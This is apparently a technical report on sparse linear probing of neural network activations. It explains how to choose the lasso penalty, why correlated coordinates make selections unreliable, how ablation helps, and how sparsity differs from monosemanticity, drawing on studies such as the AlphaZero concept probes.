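At λ = 0.13 the relevant weight is too small by 0.13, which adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the squared error. At λ = 0.095 this shrinkage adds only 0.009, and the eleven irrelevant coordinates have such small weights that together they add less than 0.002. A λ of about 0.095 is close to the best for prediction here, but a researcher who used it would report that the property depends on twelve coordinates, when it depends on only one.

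Even at a larger λ, the lasso can select irrelevant coordinates because it shrinks the weights of relevant ones. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) describes how this happens when many coordinates are relevant. Each shrunken weight leaves part of its coordinate's contribution unexplained, and the unexplained parts act as extra noise, which may correlate by chance with irrelevant coordinates. If 50 coordinates in the example were relevant, a λ of 0.13 would add about 0.85 (50 × 0.017) to the variance of the residuals, and the lasso would select about ten irrelevant coordinates instead of almost none.

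These results are a reason to distrust a large support chosen by cross-validation, but they don't show that every extra coordinate is useless. *A Permutation Approach for Selecting the Penalty Parameter in Penalized Model Selection* (Sabourin, Valdar and Nobel, 2014) reports simulations with 500 variables, 1 to 20 of them relevant. Of the methods compared, cross-validation found the largest share of the relevant variables, but its selections also had the highest proportion of irrelevant ones.

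### Refitting without the penalty

The last column of the table shows the effect of refitting the probe on the selected coordinates without a penalty, to remedy shrinkage. A refitted three-coordinate probe is as accurate as those three coordinates allow. In the earlier example of a property spread evenly over 100 coordinates, refitting raises the share of variance explained at λ = 0.05 from 75 to 100 per cent.

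Without refitting, probes with few coordinates lose accuracy both from the missing coordinates and from the shrinkage, because they also have the largest λ. A plot of accuracy against the number of coordinates therefore makes the property look less sparse than it is. Using the AUC only partly avoids this problem. The AUC depends on how a probe ranks the texts, and multiplying every weight by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking. But the lasso subtracts a roughly constant amount from each weight, which can change it. With λ = 0.1, weights of 0.5 and 0.15 become 0.4 and 0.05, so the second coordinate has little influence left.

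Refitting also changes which λ is best. In the example, refitting at λ = 0.095 makes the probe's error ten times larger, because it restores the full estimated weights of the eleven irrelevant coordinates, each around 0.1 in absolute value. At λ = 0.13, where the probe usually includes no irrelevant coordinates, refitting reduces the error by a factor of more than four. If a researcher intends to refit, cross-validation should measure the error of the refitted probes. In this example, that alone would move the choice towards the larger λ and the correct single coordinate.

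The same correction is useful for sparse codes. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) express each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen with an L1 penalty. They then recompute the sizes of the non-zero entries without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small even when it has picked the right directions. The bias has the same cause in a sparse probe, although there the zeros are in the weights rather than the activations.

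If the selected coordinates separate the two classes perfectly, an unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution, so the refit needs a very small ridge penalty. Refitting on the texts used for selection also exaggerates the weights of any coordinates selected by chance, so the reported accuracy should always come from texts used for neither selection nor refitting.

### Charging for each coordinate

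The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) penalises the number of coordinates directly. Among the probes on the path, it selects the one that minimises

−2ℓ + k log n,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the probe fits its training texts, and k is the number of non-zero weights. With 1,000 texts, each additional coordinate must raise 2ℓ by at least 6.9 to be worth including. The criterion comes from an approximation to the probability that a model is correct given the data, so it is closer to the purpose of a sparsity test than cross-validation is. But Sabourin and colleagues point out that its use for selecting variables with the lasso has no theoretical justification.

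BIC adds 6.9 for each selected coordinate however many are available, which is a weakness in wide layers. If a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates and none is related to the property, about 35 of them will raise 2ℓ by more than 6.9 by chance. The *extended BIC* allows for this by adding 2γ log C(p, k), where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates from p, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher sets. With γ = 1, the first coordinate must raise 2ℓ by 6.9 + 16.6 = 23.5, and the chance that at least one of the 4,096 irrelevant coordinates does so is about 1 in 200. A larger γ gives a smaller support, so the researcher has to choose γ instead of λ, though γ at least has a standard range.

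### The level of noise

Another approach is to work out how large λ must be to exclude coordinates that have nothing to do with the property. The covariance of such a coordinate with the noise is zero on average, but in a sample of n texts it has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The largest of p such covariances is typically around √(2 log p) standard errors from zero. This suggests

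λ = σ√(2 log p / n).

For σ = 1, p = 4,096 and n = 1,000, the result is about 0.13, the larger value in the table above. Most theorems about the lasso assume a penalty of this size, up to a constant factor. In practice σ is unknown, and estimating it from the residuals of a fit requires already having chosen a λ. *On the Sensitivity of the Lasso to the Number of Predictor Variables* (2014) notes that researchers choose λ from the data, by cross-validation or an information criterion such as BIC, but that existing theory does not cover a λ chosen this way.

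*Calibration on shuffled labels* avoids estimating σ. Sabourin and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Shuffle the labels among the texts at random. This destroys any relation between embedding and label but leaves the embeddings as they were.
2. Compute λ_max for the shuffled labels. This is the smallest penalty that correctly keeps every coordinate out.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and take the median.
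4. Fit the lasso to the real labels with that λ.

For 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates and 1,000 texts, with a label of variance 1, the median is about 0.12, close to the formula's 0.13. Shuffling improves on the formula when coordinates are correlated, as they are in real embeddings. Correlated coordinates give fewer independent chances of a lucky match, so the right λ is smaller, and shuffling adjusts for this without a model of the correlations. It is also fast because it computes only the start of the path.

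Using the median is fairly lenient. If the property has no relation to the embedding, the probe will still select at least one coordinate about half the time. Sabourin and colleagues mention an earlier procedure that takes the maximum over 25 shuffles, which rarely admits an irrelevant coordinate but varies more from run to run. When a property is easy to predict, shuffling makes the penalty too strong, because the shuffled labels keep their full variance and the procedure treats all of it as noise. If a probe can explain 75 per cent of the variance, the true σ is half the label's standard deviation, so the calibrated λ is about twice as large as it needs to be.

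One can also shuffle the labels to judge the lasso's selections along the whole path of λ values. *Marginal false discovery rates for penalized regression models* (2016) counts how many variables the lasso selects from shuffled data at each λ and divides this by the number it selects from the real data. If a probe selects 40 coordinates with the real labels and an average of 4 with shuffled ones, about 10 per cent of the 40 are probably noise. In one of the paper's simulations, the method estimated that 4 per cent of the selected variables were noise when the true share was 1 per cent. The method doesn't count a coordinate as noise if it has no effect of its own but is correlated with one that does, and neural networks are likely to have many such coordinates.

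Sabourin and colleagues compared the rules on two real datasets. The first task was to recognise web advertisements using 4,290 mostly yes-or-no variables, and the second was to distinguish two subtypes of breast tumour using the activity of 17,007 genes. The figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

| Rule | Adverts: variables | Adverts: test errors | Tumours: genes | Tumours: test errors |
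|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 123.7 | 3.5% | 85.8 | 8.1% |
| BIC | 35.6 | 5.1% | 18.5 | 14.6% |
| Shuffled labels | 26.5 | 6.5% | 22.9 | 13.0% |

Cross-validation kept three to five times as many variables as the other rules, and its predictions were clearly the best. Some of the extra variables may well have been useful. But cross-validation also chose a smaller λ, which shrank the weights less, so we can't tell from this comparison how well the other rules' variables would have predicted after refitting.

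Noise-based rules are limited as tests of sparsity because their result depends on the number of texts. In the earlier example, the property is spread evenly over 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a covariance of 0.1. With 100 texts, calibration on shuffled labels gives a λ of about 0.27, and four or five coordinates exceed it by luck. With 4,000 texts and the same embedding, λ is about 0.04 and the probe keeps all 100. These rules select coordinates whose relation to the property is too strong to be chance, and with enough data almost any real relation qualifies, however weak. They are better used to set a minimum for λ, below which the selected coordinates may be noise.

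### One path, several answers

The definition of sparsity at the start of this report leads to a different rule, which is to choose the sparsest probe whose accuracy is within ε of the dense probe's. In an invented example, a dense ridge probe has a validation AUC of 0.945, and the refitted probes along the path score as follows.

| Coordinates used | Validation AUC | Rule that selects this probe |
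|---|---|---|
| 812 | 0.942 | None |
| 140 | 0.945 (standard error 0.004) | Cross-validation |
| 22 | 0.942 | One standard error |
| 3 | 0.910 | Within 0.035 of the dense probe |

Cross-validation selects 140 coordinates because that probe has the highest AUC. The one-standard-error rule accepts any probe with an AUC of at least 0.945 − 0.004 = 0.941, and the smallest such probe has 22 coordinates. The three-coordinate probe is acceptable only if ε is about 0.035 or more.

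So with the same basis and data, the property needs 140, 22 or 3 coordinates depending on the rule. Someone hoping to show that the embedding is interpretable could accurately report 3, and a sceptic could accurately report 140. The result of the one-standard-error rule also depends on the number of validation texts. With four times as many, the standard error would be about 0.002 and the cut-off 0.943, and if the AUCs stayed the same, the rule would select 140 coordinates instead of 22.

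The tolerance ε is at least an explicit choice, and the researcher can fix it before seeing the results. It is easier to judge as a share of the dense probe's improvement over guessing. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the dense probe gains 0.445 and the three coordinates gain 0.41, or 92 per cent of that. Whether the remaining 8 per cent matters depends on the purpose. Three coordinates that achieve most of the gain are a good place to start for a person trying to find out where a network represents French, but they may not be good enough for a filter that must catch nearly every French text.

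Researchers should therefore report the whole curve of accuracy against the number of coordinates. The number of coordinates should be on a logarithmic scale, because the step from 1 to 3 usually matters more than the step from 801 to 803. The plot should show the accuracy of refitted probes on held-out texts, along with the dense probe's accuracy and the curves for randomly rotated bases. If accuracy jumps to nearly the dense level at two or three coordinates and then stays flat, the property is sparse in that basis under any reasonable rule. If accuracy climbs steadily up to several hundred coordinates, the property is spread out. Cross-validation could select 140 coordinates in both cases, so reporting only that number would hide the difference.

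A curve lets readers apply their own tolerance, but a researcher who wants a particular list of coordinates to study must still choose λ. Another option is to fix the number of coordinates in advance, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their k-sparse probes.

### The AlphaZero concept probes

A well-known study of a chess program shows how much the interpretation of an L1 probe depends on these details. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) investigated whether its network had nevertheless come to represent concepts that human players use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) published a peer-reviewed version under the same title.

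The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the board's 64 squares. A concept was any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player to move has both bishops, or whether that player is in check. Others were quantities, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or the scores that the chess engine Stockfish 8 gives for material, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 concepts themselves and took the others from Stockfish.

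They sampled positions from 100,000 recorded human games and removed duplicates. For concepts with continuous values, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions and kept another 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the two classes, which left at least 50,363 training positions. They fitted a separate L1-penalised probe for each concept and layer, at many stages of the network's training, and used the validation data to choose λ from either {0.003, 0.006, 0.01} or {0.01, 0.1}.

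Three controls made the scores easier to interpret. Probes on the network's input measured how much of a concept was already linearly readable from the board. Probes on the untrained network measured how much a random transformation of the board would add. Probes trained to predict random targets had test scores of zero everywhere.

Many concepts were hard to read from the input or the untrained network but easy to read from the trained one. Their scores often stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores typically rose over roughly the first ten layers, then levelled off. Some concepts didn't follow this pattern. For example, Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, but later became harder.

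The positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong included 12 where its prediction was too favourable to White. In all 12, Black's queen could be captured during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network looks slightly ahead in such exchanges, whereas Stockfish does this in its search.

This is good evidence that the trained network makes many human concepts linearly readable, and of when and where it does so. It is much weaker evidence that the concepts are sparse. The 2021 version gives overfitting as the reason for the L1 penalty, a natural worry with 16,384 weights per probe, but a ridge penalty also guards against overfitting and doesn't favour short lists of coordinates. The 2021 version also claims that a small fraction of the neurons is enough to predict a concept, but the text gives no counts of non-zero weights, and the main text of the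 2022 version does not repeat the claim. Even 1 per cent of a layer this size would be 164 activations, far too many for a person to study for each of more than a hundred concepts.

Guessing the missing counts is risky because of how the study chose λ. Validation accuracy favours penalties that let in irrelevant coordinates, and two or three values cover only a small part of the path. The values may also have been low. The study's loss divides the squared error by n, so a λ of 0.01 is 0.005 in the convention used here. If the activations and a continuous concept had variance 1, the noise-level formula for 16,384 coordinates and 100,000 positions would give 0.014σ. The value 0.005 is below this unless the probe explains at least 87 per cent of the concept's variance.

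The random-target probes also don't show whether λ is large enough. If λ is too small, a probe fitted to random targets can have hundreds of non-zero weights and still score zero on the test set, because those weights predict nothing. Testing sparsity with this control would require counting the non-zero weights as well as measuring accuracy.

The 2021 paper acknowledges that a sparse probe may penalise concepts that the network represents across many neurons. A low score could therefore mean either that the concept is missing from the layer or that it is spread over too many activations for the chosen λ. Fitting a dense probe to the same activations would help to separate these cases. If the dense probe succeeded where the L1 probe failed, the concept would be readable but distributed.

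## When the selected coordinates cannot be trusted

Suppose a probe with three coordinates predicts whether a text is French almost as well as the dense probe. This supports the claim that three coordinates are enough for prediction, which accuracy on held-out texts tests directly. The fit is much weaker evidence that the network itself uses these three coordinates for French, because many different sets of coordinates can predict a property about equally well.

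The lasso's selection can be unreliable mainly because coordinates are correlated. Suppose the activations of two neurons, A and B, have a correlation of 0.99, and their covariances with the property in a sample of 1,000 texts are 0.500 and 0.497. For λ between 0.2 and 0.5, the lasso selects only A, because B adds so little once A is included. But the difference between the two covariances has a sampling error of about 0.0045 (if the property has variance 1), so another 1,000 texts could easily reverse their order, and the lasso would then select B alone. The predictions would hardly change, but the researcher would report a different "French neuron".

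If coordinates A and B are exact copies, the lasso doesn't have a unique solution. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) points out that one can divide the weight between two identical variables in any proportion without changing the objective. Which one appears in the support then depends on the software. The network's later layers may read A and ignore B, or the reverse, and one can't tell which from the activations.

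### The irrepresentable condition

If only A matters, enough texts will eventually distinguish it from B. Correlation can also cause an error that no amount of data removes. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. Let S be the set of coordinates whose true weights w_S are not zero. Write C_SS for the covariances of these coordinates with one another and C_jS for their covariances with some irrelevant coordinate j. The *irrepresentable condition* is that for every irrelevant j,

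|C_jS C_SS⁻¹ sign(w_S)| < 1.

The product C_jS C_SS⁻¹ lists the coefficients from an ordinary regression that predicts coordinate j from the relevant coordinates. We reverse the sign of each coefficient whose relevant coordinate has a negative true weight, then add the coefficients. The condition requires this sum to lie between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu proved that, apart from borderline cases, the lasso reliably finds the true support in large samples if and only if this condition holds.

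The condition follows from how the lasso shrinks weights. Suppose the probe contains only the relevant coordinates. Shrinkage leaves part of the property unexplained, and each relevant coordinate has covariance λ or −λ with that part. Coordinate j is partly a combination of the relevant coordinates, so its covariance with the unexplained part is λ times the total above. The lasso leaves j out only if this covariance is at most λ in absolute value. Since λ multiplies both sides, changing it doesn't affect whether the condition holds.

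The condition fails in this small example. Coordinates 1 and 2 are independent, each with variance 1, and the property is their sum, so each has a true weight of 1. Coordinate 3 also has variance 1 and correlates 0.6 with both, but its true weight is 0. Its covariance with the property is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for each of the others, so coordinate 3 enters the probe first.

| λ | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 3 |
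|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

As λ falls, the probe uses only coordinate 3 until λ reaches 0.7, and then it uses all three coordinates. Coordinate 3's weight shrinks with λ but reaches zero only at λ = 0, so no positive λ selects coordinates 1 and 2 alone. These results use exact covariances, so they describe what happens with unlimited data. In a real sample, even a regression with λ = 0 gives every coordinate some weight.

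The probe that uses only coordinate 3 is fine for prediction, because that coordinate explains 72 per cent of the property's variance, while coordinate 1 or 2 alone explains 50 per cent. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the property depends on coordinate 3.

The signs of the weights matter too. If coordinate 2 had a true weight of −1, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the lasso could find the right support. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 observations and coefficients of 2/3 instead of 0.6. With true weights of 2 and 3, the irrelevant variable entered the model first and never left, but with weights of −2 and 3, a suitable λ excluded it.

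If a property depends on a single coordinate, the condition always holds unless another coordinate is a perfect copy. The condition is more likely to fail as the number of relevant coordinates grows. With q relevant coordinates, it is guaranteed to hold if all correlations are below 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value, which is 0.33 for two coordinates and 0.053 for ten. Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices for 256 variables. With 32 relevant variables, the condition held for 19.5 per cent of the matrices, and with 64 it held for none of the 1,000 they drew. A network's activations don't have random correlations, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

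A deeper problem with applying this theory to networks is that, in the theory, the relevant variables generate the outcome. A text is French whatever the network's activations are, so a probing experiment has no true weights in that sense. The nearest equivalent is the best linear predictor given unlimited data. Even recovering that predictor's support perfectly would not show that the network's later layers use those coordinates.

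### Elastic net, resampling and removal

The *elastic net* adds a ridge penalty to the L1 penalty, so that near-copies enter the probe together. Splitting a weight of 0.4 equally between two identical coordinates leaves the sum of absolute weights at 0.4 but cuts the sum of squares from 0.16 to 0.08, so the equal split becomes the unique best solution. Zou and Hastie proved that if two coordinates have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, their weights differ by at most a constant times √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where λ₂ is the strength of the ridge penalty. The square root is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 and 1 for a correlation of 0.5.

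With the elastic net, the researcher has two penalty strengths to choose. Both penalties shrink the weights, and this double shrinkage made predictions poor in Zou and Hastie's experiments until they scaled the weights back up by a factor of 1 + λ₂. The most awkward problem for a sparsity test is that near-copies raise the number of selected coordinates, so a neuron with four near-copies counts as five coordinates. The elastic net also doesn't solve the three-coordinate problem. Coordinate 3 has a positive weight in that example at every setting that selects anything, because spreading weight onto it also reduces the ridge penalty.

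*Stability selection* looks for coordinates that the lasso selects again and again. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the texts.
2. Fit the lasso over a range of λ and record which coordinates it selects at each value.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each coordinate, find the λ at which the lasso selected it most often, and keep the coordinate if that frequency reaches a cut-off, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

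The choice of cut-off, π, matters less than the choice of λ does in an ordinary fit, and it bounds the expected number of irrelevant coordinates kept. If the lasso selects q of p coordinates on average over the whole range of λ, that number is at most q²/((2π − 1)p). With 4,096 coordinates and a cut-off of 0.9, a range of λ that selects 57 coordinates guarantees at most one mistake on average. But the proof assumes that the irrelevant coordinates are interchangeable, which, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), essentially means that each has the same probability of selection. In a real layer, an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one is more likely to be selected than the rest.

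Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data on vitamin production in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the measurements of all but six of the 4,088 genes, so that only those six could be relevant. Cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Three of the six unshuffled genes stood out from the shuffled ones on the ordinary lasso path, while stability selection ranked four of the six ahead of every shuffled gene.

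Near-copies also cause problems for this method. If the lasso selects A in half of the samples and its near-copy B in the other half, neither reaches a cut-off of 0.6, and the researcher may miss a property that the layer clearly represents. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related set is selected, but this requires defining the sets.

Resampling also can't correct an error that every sample repeats. In the three-coordinate example, the ordinary lasso selects coordinate 3 every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the *randomised lasso* for such cases. It increases the penalty on randomly chosen coordinates in each fit. Suppose that each coordinate's penalty doubles with probability one half. With a small λ, coordinates 1 and 2 then enter in all eight combinations of penalties and coordinate 3 in only five, or 62.5 per cent. A cut-off of 0.9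 correctly excludes coordinate 3, but a cut-off of 0.6 still includes it. The randomised lasso selected all six real genes before any shuffled one. Running 100 fits takes roughly three times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation when there are more coordinates than texts.

A researcher who wants to find all the redundant coordinates can fit a sparse probe, delete the coordinates it selects, and fit another probe to the rest, repeating until accuracy falls to a level fixed in advance. If the first round selects A, the second will probably select B. Gurnee and colleagues say that sparse probing needs a procedure like this to find every important neuron, because the sparsest probe leaves out redundant ones. Later rounds increasingly select coordinates that merely correlate with the property. The procedure produces a list of candidates but does not show which ones the network uses.

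### Fixing the number of coordinates

Instead of choosing λ, one can choose the number of coordinates, k, and look for the best set of that size. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to do this.

Ranking by *class-mean difference* is the simplest method. It computes each neuron's average activation on examples with the property minus its average on examples without it, then keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute differences. For a yes-or-no property, this difference is proportional to the covariance between the neuron's activation and the property, so uncorrelated neurons would enter the lasso in the same order. Because the method judges each neuron separately, it may select several that are copies of one another.

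Another way to choose k neurons is to fit one L1-penalised probe with many non-zero weights and keep the k neurons with the largest absolute weights. Each neuron's weight depends on the other neurons in the probe, which discourages selecting neurons that duplicate each other, but it also depends on the penalty strength λ.

*Adaptive thresholding* starts by fitting a probe with both L1 and ridge penalties to a large set of neurons. It then keeps the neurons with the largest weights, refits the probe on them, and repeats, keeping fewer neurons each time. This gives a probe at each size with little extra computation, but a neuron removed early can't be added back.

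*Optimal sparse probing* searches for the set of coordinates of a given size that best fits the training data, and proves that the set is optimal. Its cutting-plane algorithm keeps a bound on how well any set of that size could fit, and tightens it until the best set found so far meets the bound.

These methods give different results on the three-coordinate example. The percentages are shares of the variance explained after refitting, and the table lists coordinate 1 when coordinates 1 and 2 tie.

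| Method | Best single coordinate | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance (class-mean difference) | 3 (72%) | 3 and 1 (78%) |
| L1 weight at λ = 0.6 | 3 (72%) | 3 and 1 (78%) |
| L1 weight at λ = 0.35 | 1 (50%) | 1 and 2 (100%) |
| Adaptive thresholding, weak penalty | 1 (50%) | 1 and 2 (100%) |
| Optimal search | 3 (72%) | 1 and 2 (100%) |

Only the optimal search is right in both columns. No ranking could be right in both, because the top two coordinates in a ranking always include the top one, and here the best pair doesn't contain the best single coordinate. The example also shows that keeping only the largest L1 weights can recover a support that the lasso misses at every λ.

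On real neurons, the choice of method made little difference to accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged examples that have the property) and *recall* (the share of examples with the property that the probe flags). They averaged the scores over more than 100 properties and seven language models, using the best layer for each.

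| Method | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 3 | F1, k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weight | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With eight neurons, the optimal search scored slightly below the L1 ranking. One likely reason is that it considered only the 50 neurons with the largest class-mean differences and stopped after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k. Filtering by class-mean difference can exclude useful neurons. For example, if one neuron responds to French plus some unrelated signal and another responds only to that signal, the second has no class-mean difference, so the filter would discard it. But subtracting the second from the first would leave a clean measure of French.

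### Accuracy is not the quality of a ranking

Many studies rank coordinates with a probe and then use the same probe's accuracy on the top k to show that the ranking is good. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that accuracy also depends on how good the probe is, so a strong classifier with badly chosen coordinates can score higher than a weak one with the right coordinates.

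They tested this on multilingual BERT, a language model whose word embeddings have 768 coordinates. The tests covered 156 cases, drawn from grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages and three layers. They used two classifiers, one linear and one that assumes each coordinate follows a normal distribution. Each classifier produced a ranking of the coordinates, and the difference between class means gave a third. They then tested both classifiers with each ranking, its reverse, and a random ranking.

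In almost half the cases, the rankings did better than random order, and random order did better than the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the other cases, one classifier using a random or even reversed ranking could beat the other using its own ranking. The normal-distribution classifier often won partly by memorising which words had which labels. Antverg and Belinkov detected this by giving words random labels, which the classifier also learned relatively well. With small sets of coordinates, the linear classifier was more accurate with the normal-distribution classifier's ranking than with its own.

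A fair comparison of rankings must therefore use the same classifier for all of them, as Gurnee and colleagues did by always refitting a logistic regression. They also argue that optimal sparse probes answer the objection, because if a set is provably the best for its probe, a poor ranking can't be the reason for a poor score. This is a good answer, but the proof covers only the 50 neurons that passed the filter, and only when the search finishes in time. It also doesn't show how close the runner-up was. If A and B are near-copies, the search can prove that A fits the sample better than B even when the difference is due to chance.

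### Faults in the dataset

A selected coordinate may also predict something other than the property the researcher has in mind. A probe for politicians whose negative examples are random words may find a coordinate that responds to any person. Using only the names of other people as negatives solves that problem, but then a coordinate that responds to all political content, including "The Democratic Party", separates politicians from the negatives just as well as one that responds only to politicians. The negatives need to include both other people and political text that isn't about politicians.

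Gurnee and colleagues trained each of their probes for two-word phrases, such as "social security", on 2,000 positive examples, 4,000 negatives with the same first word and 4,000 with the same second word, so that a probe couldn't identify the phrase from either word alone. These examples can't establish whether a neuron also responds to phrases containing neither word.

Averaging activations over a text can cause a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues did this for each neuron when probing for a text's language. After averaging, a neuron that responds only to French nouns looks much like one that responds to all French words, so they had to check the neuron's activations word by word afterwards.

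Sampling can hide rare features almost completely. For example, a neuron might respond to both the titles of scientific papers and section headings. If every 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text include one from a title and two from headings, a researcher who collects 1,000 title tokens and 4,000 random others will get only about eight heading tokens. Titles would then account for 99 per cent of the tokens that activate the neuron in this dataset, compared with 33 per cent in ordinary text.

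Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Researchers can detect this problem by running the neuron on ordinary text and counting what activates it, provided that the text contains enough of the rare feature. Held-out texts don't reveal the problem if they come from the same sampling procedure.

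### What ablation adds

A regression only uses the activations, so it can't show what the rest of the network does with them. *Ablation* tests this by changing a coordinate, usually to zero, running the remaining layers and measuring how the output changes. If later layers use coordinate A but not coordinate B, ablating A changes the output and ablating B doesn't, however closely their values match.

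When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one French neuron at zero in a small model, the model's average prediction loss on French text rose by 8 per cent, while its loss on other text barely changed. No probe score could provide this evidence that the model uses the neuron. But ablating neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts.

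An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, though. The neuron may only reflect a fact that the network worked out earlier, or other neurons may carry the same information. In the second case, near-copies mislead ablation as they mislead the lasso, since one coordinate can make up for the loss of another. The remedy is to ablate all the redundant coordinates together, using the list from iterative removal.

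Zero may also be a poor replacement value for a coordinate. Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in an early layer of BERT without affecting its output in most cases. When they zeroed more, the errors were mostly common words or stray punctuation, not changes in the grammatical property. They had more success moving coordinates towards the average for another class. For Spanish gender, shifting the 50 coordinates with the largest class-mean differences altered 49 per cent of the model's predicted words, and 37 per cent of all predictions became the same word in another gender. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates altered 1 per cent of predictions, and none became the same word in another gender.

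In most of the shifting experiments on this model, class-mean difference found more effective coordinates than the rankings from the two classifiers, although it had usually done worse than them in the probing tests. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that information in an embedding is not the same as information the model uses. That is probably right, but the comparison favours class-mean difference because each shift is a multiple of that difference. The multiple was as high as eight for the top-ranked coordinates, which may have pushed them well beyond the values they take on real text. A fairer test would move every ranking's coordinates by the same total distance and keep them within their normal range.

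## Few coordinates per property is not one property per coordinate

A single neuron can predict a property almost perfectly and still respond to many unrelated things. A table of an invented layer can show how, with a row for each feature and a column for each coordinate. A plus sign means the coordinate's activation rises when the feature is present, a minus sign means it falls, and a blank means it doesn't change.

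| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | + | | | | | |
| French text | | + | | | | |
| HTTP requests (no labels) | | + | | | | |
| Anger | | | + | + | | |
| Formality | | | | | + | + |
| Past tense | | | | | + | − |

Sparse regression measures how many coordinates a probe needs to predict one property. Monosemanticity means that a coordinate responds to only one feature. This claim covers every feature the network represents, so a coordinate's response to HTTP requests counts even though nobody labelled them.

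The table includes all four combinations of few or several coordinates per property with clean or mixed columns. One coordinate is enough to predict Korean, and that coordinate responds to nothing else. Coordinate 2 alone is enough to predict French, at least in a dataset without HTTP requests, but it is polysemantic.

Anger needs two coordinates, although both are monosemantic. Suppose a text's anger ranges from 0 to 1. Coordinate 3 rises with anger up to 0.5 and then stays level, while coordinate 4 stays at 0 until anger reaches 0.5 and then rises with it. Their sum equals the level of anger, but if all levels are equally common, either coordinate alone explains only 80 per cent of the variance. A layer could divide the scale among twenty coordinates in the same way. Formality also needs two coordinates, 5 and 6, but both also respond to the past tense, because they are a rotation of two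 coordinates that each represent only one of these properties.

A real case like anger appears in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* by Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), who trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The second neuron wasn't a copy of the first, because the network used both to distinguish real occurrences of the feature from interference and then recover its strength.

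Every row can also need just one coordinate while no column is clean. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Code and novels rarely occur together, so later layers can use the context to distinguish the two features. Each code feature has a perfect one-coordinate probe within Python files, and each novel feature has one within novels, but all 100 neurons are polysemantic. Some sharing is unavoidable once features outnumber coordinates. If 5,120 features each had a single neuron in a layer of 512, each neuron would have ten features on average.

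### Scores for rows and columns

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) standardise the coordinates and properties, then fit a lasso for each property. They define the importance Rᵢⱼ as the absolute weight of coordinate i in the lasso for property j. They score the rows of R, which correspond to coordinates, separately from the columns, which correspond to properties.

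The score for a property is its *completeness*. With d coordinates, let qᵢⱼ be coordinate i's share of the total importance in property j's probe. Then

completeness of property j = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log_d qᵢⱼ.

The sum is the negative entropy of the shares, and the base-d logarithm keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if one coordinate has all the importance and 0 if all d coordinates are equally important.

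The score for a coordinate is its *disentanglement*. With K properties, let pᵢⱼ be property j's share of coordinate i's total importance over all the probes. Then

disentanglement of coordinate i = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ.

A coordinate's score is 1 if it matters for only one property and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average across coordinates, weighted by each one's share of the total importance in the table, so coordinates that no probe uses don't affect it.

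The two scores can be far apart. Here are two properties and three coordinates.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Property B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Disentanglement | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Share of all importance | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |

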